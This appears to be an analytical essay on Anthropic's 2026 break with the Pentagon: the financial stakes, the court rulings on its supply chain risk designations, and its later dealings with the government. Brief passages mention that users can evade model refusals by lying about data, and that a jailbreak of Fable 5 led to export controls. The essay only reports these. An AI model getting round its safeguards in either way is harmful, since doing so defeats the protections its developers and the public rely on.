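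At a hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, put the range at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. He asked the government to promise to take no further action against the company before the next hearing. James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue", so Anthropic had to allow for further penalties.

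Dario Amodei sounded much calmer in public. He said the impact would be small. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* reproduces a March statement in which Amodei wrote that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, and it also saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm."

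Both Anthropic executives had reasons to slant what they said. Anthropic had to show serious harm to get an emergency injunction, so Rao had a reason to stress the worst case. Amodei had a reason to play down the harm because he needed to keep worried customers from leaving.

Their statements are more consistent than they seem. Amodei's March statement was about the formal letter Anthropic received on March 4, which excluded the company only from contracts involving national security systems. Rao was estimating the effect of all the government's actions, including Hegseth's much broader ban. Anthropic could lose billions if customers believed the broader ban applied, but it would lose far less if they read the letter or waited for a judge to rule.

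### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed in October for an initial public offering that PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described as possibly the largest in history. A company can be sued for hiding serious problems from investors, so its prospectus is a useful check on what its executives say elsewhere.

In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic gave no dollar figure and, eight months after the ban, described the losses as possible. Lawyers write most risk warnings this way, but a company can mislead investors by describing a loss as possible when it has already happened. The wording is therefore some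 evidence that Anthropic had not yet suffered a loss it considered material.

Contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). SpaceX, by contrast, told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business. Anthropic's figure probably leaves out much of what it earned when companies such as Palantir used Claude in products for the government. That would help explain how Rao could see hundreds of millions of dollars at risk from defense work.

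Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. Nolan reported the company's warning that they might delay buying Claude, decide against it, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted a further warning that the company's views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

Anthropic told investors that it might remain a target and had no plans to change its behavior, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). This was an awkward disclosure to make just before its IPO, because investors usually like to hear that a dispute with the government is nearly over.

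### The arithmetic

When Anthropic refused in February, its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. The Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of that revenue. The Pentagon committed roughly $2 million at the start, an amount Anthropic took in about every 75 minutes at February's rate.

By the third quarter, Anthropic was earning $16.8 billion a quarter, or $67.2 billion a year. The table compares the possible losses with both rates. Rao gave ranges, so the last three rows use round numbers that fit them.

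| Possible yearly loss | Amount | Share of February's rate | Share of the third quarter's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| "Hundreds of millions" in Pentagon-related work | $500 million | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| "Multiple billions", low reading | $2 billion | 14% | 3% |
| "Multiple billions", higher reading | $5 billion | 36% | 7% |

February's rate is better for judging the decision, because Anthropic didn't know how fast it would grow. By that measure, the agreement was worth a trivial amount, but the wider threat was serious. A company can survive losing a seventh of its revenue, but it would have less to spend on the computing power it needs to keep up with rivals.

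Counting only revenue also overstates the loss, because serving customers costs money. By the spring, Anthropic was struggling to find enough computing power to meet demand, so some of the capacity it no longer needed for government work could have gone to other paying customers.

### Popularity, staff and later growth

The clearest gains came from the public. Claude rose to the top of the app store charts after the break, but downloads bring in no money unless users subscribe, and many people who install an app out of curiosity or sympathy soon stop using it.

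Anthropic also won support from people it might want to hire. The California court cited a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from speaking openly about the dangers of AI. This support could be valuable, since Amodei has said responsible practices help the company recruit. But nobody has shown how many people joined or stayed because of the refusal.

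Anthropic's revenue and valuation grew sharply in the months that followed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. The first two quarters would then total $16.4 billion, close to the figure in the headline of Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

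The dispute did not seem to deter investors either. A funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. Rao had warned two months earlier that the dispute could make raising money harder. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October.

Anthropic's growth after the refusal is poor evidence that the refusal earned the company more than it cost. Anthropic was already growing very quickly in February, and demand for AI was rising across the industry. To credit the refusal with later growth, someone would need to show that customers chose Claude because of it, perhaps through surveys or by comparing sales in places where the dispute got more and less attention. No such evidence has been published.

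Mowshowitz's explanations for slower growth in the third quarter also suggest that customers care a lot about the product, since none of them involves the Pentagon. He thought growth had slowed because users disliked several versions of Claude, a rival's new model was impressive, and Anthropic had problems with its rules on keeping customers' data. He also mentioned a claim that people use AI less in those months.

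The growth doesn't refute Rao's estimate either. He predicted what would happen if the restrictions stood in full, and the California court suspended most of them on March 26. Anthropic might also have earned a few billion dollars more this year without the dispute, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the difference amid such fast growth.

### The threat in February and the final bill

Taken literally, Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. Losing them could have ruined the company.

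Anthropic kept buying computing power from Pentagon suppliers. Augment describes a commitment to Amazon of more than $100 billion and a reported contract for $1.25 billion a month with xAI, one of the companies replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon. The full $200 million Pentagon agreement would have paid for about five days of computing under the xAI contract.

The losses Anthropic risked by refusing are much better evidence of its sincerity than the losses it suffered, because Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would suspend the ban within a month or that revenue would grow so fast. The refusal deserves the same credit for courage even if the harm turned out to be small, as long as the threat looked serious at the time.

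Anthropic might still have thought the worst was unlikely. Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, which could suggest a bluff, and the company's lawyers believed a designation would be illegal. In March, *Mantic Monday*, a post about prediction markets (where people bet on future events), reported that even after the ban, traders were largely unworried by the designation and gave it only a 28% chance of surviving in court. The post added that the consequences might not be so bad even if it did, and that Hegseth had weakened his own case by continuing to use Claude and signing a similar contract with OpenAI.

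Still, if the ban would have cost Anthropic $2 billion, the low reading of Rao's estimate, a 28% chance of it meant an expected loss of $560 million, more than five times what the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. This is only a rough guide, because the traders were betting on whether the designation would survive, while Rao was estimating the effect of a wider set of penalties. But it suggests that Anthropic risked much more than the contract itself, even if it never expected the worst.

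A critic could reply that giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. The company had told customers and employees for years that it would hold to certain limits, and some of them might have left if it had dropped the last two under pressure. If Anthropic expected a revolt like the one at Google over Project Maven, it may have thought it would lose less money by refusing, so a company that cared only about money could also have refused.

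This objection is reasonable, but it needs evidence about what Anthropic expected, and no published document shows its executives comparing the consequences of refusing with those of giving in. They would have had to believe that accepting the Pentagon's terms would hurt the company more than a government campaign to cut it off from its customers and suppliers. OpenAI signed the Pentagon's clause and, despite the criticism, remained one of Anthropic's strongest competitors. This suggests that Anthropic could have survived a similar deal, though its customers and staff may have expected more of it.

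The final cost is more useful for predicting what other companies will do. Anthropic had money, a popular product and very little government business to lose. A smaller company that depended on defense contracts could have gone bankrupt before a judge heard its case. A rival that looks at Anthropic's revenue might therefore overestimate its own ability to refuse the Pentagon and prosper.

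## What two federal courts decided

A federal judge in California suspended most of the penalties against Anthropic in March 2026 and ruled them illegal in August. The D.C. Circuit left the one remaining penalty, the second of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations, in force and upheld it in September by two votes to one.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, section 3252 and section 4713. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it received notice of the section 4713 designation on March 4 but did not get the formal determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

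Congress gave suppliers 60 days to challenge a section 4713 designation and allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear the challenge, according to the September opinion in Clearinghouse's case file. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors in an ordinary trial court. It therefore filed a petition in Washington and a civil complaint in California on the same day, Lawfare reported.

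The table compares the two laws, based on the two courts' opinions.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data", or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Certain information technology products and the data on them |
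| What the Secretary must find, in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Who must get an explanation | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who must have a chance to respond first unless the matter is urgent |
| Outcome | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

The differences in wording matter because Anthropic is an American company that announced its restrictions openly. It is hard to call Anthropic "an adversary", but it certainly counts as "any person". "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", which suggests hostile intent.

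### The March injunction

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which prevents harm while a case continues but doesn't settle it. The text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* begins with Lin describing "an important public debate" over whether Claude was ready for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

She did not try to settle that debate. Her injunction returned both sides to their position on the morning of February 27, before Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The Pentagon could still do anything it could lawfully have done that morning, including replacing Claude.

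The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but did not ask it to suspend the injunction in the meantime. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Retaliation for speech

On July 30, Lin held a hearing on whether she could decide the case without a trial. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing, Parloff (2026) described the designation as unprecedented. A government lawyer would not say whether the First Amendment forbids ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin wrote in her August 27 ruling that courts had already answered that question, because criticism of the government is central to what the amendment protects.

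The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that to prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government did not dispute the second point. It argued that contract negotiations aren't protected speech, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic had also taken part in a public argument about how the government should use AI.

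Lin's best evidence of motive came from the Pentagon's own memo, in which Emil Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew when the company used the talks for public relations and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Lin added that announcing a punishment on social media before doing the required paperwork made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

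The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not. The two bans had been in force for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public.

One of Lin's arguments is weaker. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company. But on February 24 Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted those terms. He would probably have honored that offer, even though the lawyers later described a danger that didn't depend on the contract.

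Lin also considered a more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. She thought it did not apply, because a customer can end a contract but can't order other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. She wrote that the government would lose under that test too, since nobody had shown why national security required a ban at agencies with no national security role.

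### No chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from a company before taking away something the company has a legal right to. Lin held that Anthropic had a right to compete for federal contracts, though not a right to win them. The government had taken away that right while publicly calling the company a danger to the country, and the two together were enough to require notice and a hearing.

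She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the court held that the government should first have told the company the unclassified reasons and let it reply. The government can skip this step in an emergency, such as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

Lin saw no emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had time to raise its fear of sabotage with Anthropic and let the company respond.

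### A designation outside the statute

Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because its restrictions gave it an "operational veto". Lin disagreed. She read section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a network, not a position that a company states openly in negotiations. Otherwise the Secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would mean nothing.

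The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any, either in his determination or in six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganization, but nobody had changed the rule.

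Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the determination the day after that. An outside vendor's earlier report on Anthropic was dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum and contained no evidence of the risks he later cited.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She refused, because he had never withdrawn the order and contractors had good reason to take it seriously.

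### What Anthropic did not win

Anthropic lost its claim that neither statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. It relied on the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She condemned Trump's order as retaliation but left open whether a president could give a similar order for a legitimate reason.

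She also ruled for agencies that had not taken part in the ban, including the National Endowment for the Arts and the Social Security Administration. Several others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on one of the five claims because they had taken only interim steps.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic had never asked the court to make the Pentagon keep using Claude.

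Lin canceled the section 3252 designation and approved a permanent injunction against carrying out the bans. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days, noting that the government had obeyed the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit in April

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

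The court did accept that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and moved quickly for that reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The docket records no dissent from that order, even from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later voted for Anthropic. She may have doubted the designation from the start but hesitated to interfere with the military during a war before hearing the full case.

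The judges heard arguments on May 19 and asked for more briefs two days later. In early June, Anthropic told them that the Pentagon had answered its request to reconsider the designation. A second petition soon joined the first, and the judges asked for still more briefs, this time over Henderson's objection.

### Katsas's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September 25 majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713. They relied mainly on Claude's built-in restrictions and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation, which they said left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

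These facts don't fit sabotage well, because Anthropic told its customers about the restrictions. They fit better under the law's broad reference to anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. But a model that refuses a request because of its training is behaving as its maker intended and disclosed. If the law covers such refusals, a power that the Pentagon could use against spies also applies to ordinary design choices.

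According to Clearinghouse, Katsas thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. That is a good reason for judges to be cautious about predicting how an AI model will behave in combat. It is less helpful in deciding what Congress meant by "supply chain risk", which is the kind of legal question judges regularly answer.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes Katsas at length on the First Amendment. Katsas agreed that the amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but he saw "no causal connection between the two".

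Katsas based his argument on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet in 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon gave it work and sought more. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay called for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent statements" but noted that even Hegseth's angriest post was about access to Claude "for every lawful purpose".

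Katsas also rejected the due process claim. He wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest them.

### Henderson's dissent

Volokh reports that Henderson, in dissent, found the law did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to reach the First Amendment claim. Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's view, so the summary has almost certainly dropped a "not".

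She applied the same "any person" language as her colleagues and still concluded that it did not cover Anthropic, so the broader wording of section 4713 does not decide the case by itself. But she did not endorse Lin's finding of retaliation, so Lin is the only judge who has ruled in a final decision that the government punished Anthropic for its speech.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings can both be in force because they apply to different acts. For example, a company might sell navigation software to the Navy and scheduling software to hospitals.

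- Under Hegseth's February order, it could not have done any business with Anthropic. Lin struck down that order.
- Under the section 4713 designation, it can't use Claude in its work for the Navy. The D.C. Circuit upheld that restriction, which Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes as covering contractors' Pentagon work.
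- It can use Claude in the hospital software, and civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic if they choose.

Anthropic therefore kept most of its business, but Lin's ruling on section 3252 did little for its military sales because the other designation still excluded it from Pentagon work.

The difference in scope also explains some of the disagreement about motive. Katsas was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion. A supplier's refusal to sign a contract is a good reason to stop buying from it, and perhaps to stop others from using its product in military work. Lin had to account for wider measures, and the refusal doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to drop Claude too.

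The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for arguing in public, and Katsas thought it acted because the company would not sign. Michael's memo supports both, because he listed the contract terms as well as the press coverage among the reasons the risk had grown. The courts also asked slightly different questions. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, she made the government prove it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

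Katsas better explains why the break came in late February even though Anthropic's views were not new, but Lin better explains why it involved a public denunciation and penalties far beyond the contract.

They also disagree about notice. Lin thought the Pentagon had no excuse for acting before giving notice, while Katsas thought a hearing afterward was enough. Section 4713 lets the Secretary delay notice if he finds an urgent national security need. But Michael was still hoping for a deal on March 4, which makes the urgency doubtful.

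### The petition for rehearing

After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13, it asked for a rehearing by the full court (en banc).

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. Frazier argued that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. This objection is strong if the case depends on a word like "manipulate", which in ordinary English can describe almost any deliberate change to a product. Judges who stick closely to a law's text could answer that Congress chose the broad word and can replace it.

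The technology industry is worried about the precedent. CCIA, a trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had backed Anthropic in court, so its objection was expected, but many companies sell software that blocks some uses by design, and they can't easily tell from this case which restrictions the Pentagon would accept.

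The petition was still pending on November 20. Even if the full court takes the case, as Morse expects, the designation will remain in force until the judges cancel or suspend it. There is no known later decision in either case, and no known government appeal of Lin's August ruling. The Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only her March injunction.

### Two readings of the refusal

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere, because the First Amendment protects even companies that exaggerate their principles, and a sincere company can still lose if a statute allows the government to exclude it.

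Neither case went to trial, so nobody cross-examined Anthropic's executives in court about their sworn statements. The government's failure to contradict those statements is strong evidence for them when the government knew the facts. Pentagon officials attended the February 24 meeting, for example, and could have disputed Anthropic's account of what Hegseth said. But the government had no way to know whether Anthropic's leaders believed the company's declaration that the two bans were essential to its purpose, so the lack of a challenge reveals little about their motives.

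The ruling Anthropic lost is more useful to its defenders on this point. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon cut Anthropic off because the company would not sign, so it lost the business by keeping its limits. Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public. On her account, some of the harm to Anthropic came from arguing publicly, and a critic could say that it wanted the attention.

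## Anthropic's dealings with the government after the break

Anthropic and the Pentagon kept negotiating for several days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, but did not reach a deal. For the rest of 2026, Anthropic was suing the administration while helping parts of it with computer security. It also joined voluntary safety commitments signed with Trump.

### "We are very close here"

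On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael emailed Dario Amodei about the contract. He had gone over Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received his letter about it on March 4.

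The Pentagon had sounded much less friendly in public. Sam Altman, who had just strengthened the surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract, was urging officials to offer Anthropic the same terms. The Pentagon responded, according to Axios, that it was always willing to have a "reasonable discussion" but that Anthropic hadn't wanted one.

Only some of the terms under discussion are known. In a memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that near the end of the February talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this the one line that exactly matched what Anthropic feared most and found the request "very suspicious". His account fits press reports that bulk data on Americans was the last obstacle. If he was right, the Pentagon had already accepted some version of the weapons ban.

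According to AIChief's summary of a court declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Michael's "very close" referred to both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI's new clause on purchased data, published two days before the email, may have given the two sides wording they could both accept, though no source confirms this.

The email doesn't show which side had changed its position. Michael was responding to a draft by Amodei, so Anthropic might have softened its terms, or the Pentagon might have decided it could accept them. Amodei's last draft would be better evidence than either man's public statements, because a reader could compare it with Anthropic's demands of February 27.

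On March 5, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating with Michael again. But two days after his email, Michael publicly denied that any negotiations were under way, according to AIChief. By then the press had published Amodei's memo.

### The leaked memo

Amodei wrote the memo on February 27, within hours of the ban and OpenAI's deal, and The Information published it on March 4. The memo was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

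Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He also said Anthropic had supported AI regulation, told the truth about problems such as job losses, and "held our red lines with integrity". He accused Altman of supporting Anthropic in public while making it easier for the government to punish the company.

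He estimated that technical safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real" in military use, partly because users could often get around a refusal by lying to the model about the data.

Amodei wrote in an internal message that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a system that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed something to placate them. His account bears directly on the charge of safety-washing, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have had good reason to accept the offer. It could have signed the Pentagon's clause and pointed to the filter. The account is Amodei's own, but it comes from a message he later regretted, not a press release.

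The memo also helps the critics' case. Amodei wrote that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes", and that he worried most that OpenAI's employees would believe what Altman told them. Michael had accused Anthropic of using the dispute to recruit those employees. The memo shows that Amodei was thinking about Anthropic's image and OpenAI's staff on the night of the ban, though it doesn't prove Michael's accusation.

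Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked, and that the leak encouraged officials to go ahead with the designation. The dates don't support the second claim, because Hegseth signed the determination on March 3 and the government's own index dates the article about the leaked memo March 4. The leak could still have ended the White House's efforts to settle, or prevented the deal Michael thought was close.

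### The apology

In a public statement the next day, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the memo was real. He wrote that it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic had not leaked it. He apologized for its tone but did not withdraw any particular claim about OpenAI's contract or the Pentagon's offer.

He also wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon had much more in common than they had differences. He offered to supply the company's models at "nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required.

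Fortune (2026) described the statement as an attempt to cool tensions. Techdirt's headline, *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), suggested that Amodei had written it under duress. He did have reason to be afraid, since Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was not "helpful" during the phase-out. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic offered cheap models to protect troops who relied on Claude, win back a customer, or avoid prosecution.

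Investors were also pressing for a settlement. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Amodei had spoken with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that venture capital firms were seeking help from their contacts in the administration. One person briefed on the matter called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But by March Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the bans, because Amodei could no longer be seen to give in, according to the same report, without alienating employees and customers who admired his refusal.

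Amodei did not soften the bans themselves in the statement. He said the recent talks were about how to serve the Pentagon within "our two narrow exceptions", or how to leave smoothly if that proved impossible. He said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court, and it sued four days later.

### Mythos and the agencies

On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them, so Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations access to the model.

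According to the August ruling, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. It also helped secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive."

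The government also wanted Mythos. According to press reports cited in the ruling, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, began setting up rules to let agencies use it. The NSA and NASA reportedly began deploying it, even though NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services after Trump's order and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was removing Claude from its systems.

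Judge Rita Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. It reveals less about Anthropic's limits, because finding and fixing software flaws involves neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance of Americans. Even if the NSA used Mythos to break into foreign computers, that was probably within the rules, since the Pentagon's version of the usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

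The surveillance ban would matter if the NSA used Mythos to search data about Americans. In February Anthropic was willing to let the agency use Claude on material collected under FISA, but not on purchased data. The ruling does not describe the terms on which the NSA got Mythos. If they included both bans, part of the Pentagon accepted in April the limits Hegseth had refused in February. If Anthropic left out the surveillance ban, it dropped a limit it was defending in public.

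### Two models withdrawn in June

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls limit what companies may supply to foreigners, and governments usually apply them to goods such as weapons and advanced chips. Anthropic shut off access to both models that day. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), they were available again on July 1.

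Masnick (2026) wrote that the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mythos 5 was only for organizations that Anthropic had vetted. Fable 5 had similar abilities and was open to anyone, but it had extra protections and passed suspicious requests to an older model. Amazon told the government about the jailbreak, although it is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic listed Amazon's cloud business as one of two public companies that own at least a tenth of its stock.

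Here the government wanted to keep a dangerous tool out of foreign hands, and neither ban was at stake. Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of its attitude, since it was obeying an order. But the order shows how much the government could still hurt the company. Anthropic earned roughly $127 million a day in the second quarter, so losing even a tenth of its revenue during the 19-day withdrawal would have cost it about $240 million, more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid. Anthropic therefore had a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with Washington, even if it never expected another defense contract.

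### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that, under a voluntary accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

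These steps concern how companies manage their own models. They don't limit what the government may do with a model or require Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic had already promised outside review of some of its risk reports, so it probably gave up little by agreeing to auditors.

The accord brought Anthropic back into a partnership with a president who had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". That could reassure nervous customers, particularly just before the company sold shares to the public. But its main competitors made the same commitments, so Anthropic would have stood out more by staying out. It also kept fighting the administration in court and petitioned for the rehearing two weeks later.

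### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

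The NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized by Digg (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

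Telling the government first was responsible, since officials need time to protect their networks before criminals learn of a weakness. But it also gave the NSA knowledge it could use for spying. The agency both defends American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and a flaw in widely used encryption could help it read messages, possibly including Americans'.

Anthropic's surveillance ban would offer little protection here because it limits only what a customer does with Claude. An agency that has learned of a mathematical weakness can exploit it with other software. Nobody has reported that the NSA plans to do this. Anthropic could hardly have kept such a discovery from the government, but this kind of cooperation raises a problem that its two bans were not written to address.

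### Fixed limits, or a way back to the customer?

Anthropic's defenders can say all this is consistent with what Amodei said before the break, since none of the later work is known to have required a use he had ruled out. But critics can say the company apologized, gave its products away and stood beside Trump because it hoped to return to government work.

Most of these events fit both descriptions, because Anthropic did not have to choose between the customer and the bans. The lawsuit is slightly better evidence of independence, since a company that wanted to please the administration would have been tempted to drop it. But Anthropic also needs to defeat the designation before it can sell to the Pentagon again.

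The best evidence that Anthropic held firm comes from before the break. Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon and Anthropic*, thought Amodei came off well in the messages released that summer because he "held to his convictions". After the break, the bans are known to have been at stake only in the March talks. Amodei has said publicly that Anthropic was still insisting on them then, and Michael's email neither confirms nor contradicts this.

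A new Pentagon contract would be a much better test, but none is known. If Anthropic and the Pentagon sign one, the public may not see it for some time.

Such a contract would need to do more than mention both bans. Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Decoder, argued that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing US law and that Amodei's position was less principled than it looked. She also thought that companies keep usage terms deliberately vague to leave their leaders more options. Anthropic could use that vagueness to give up its limits in the details of a contract and still announce that they had survived.

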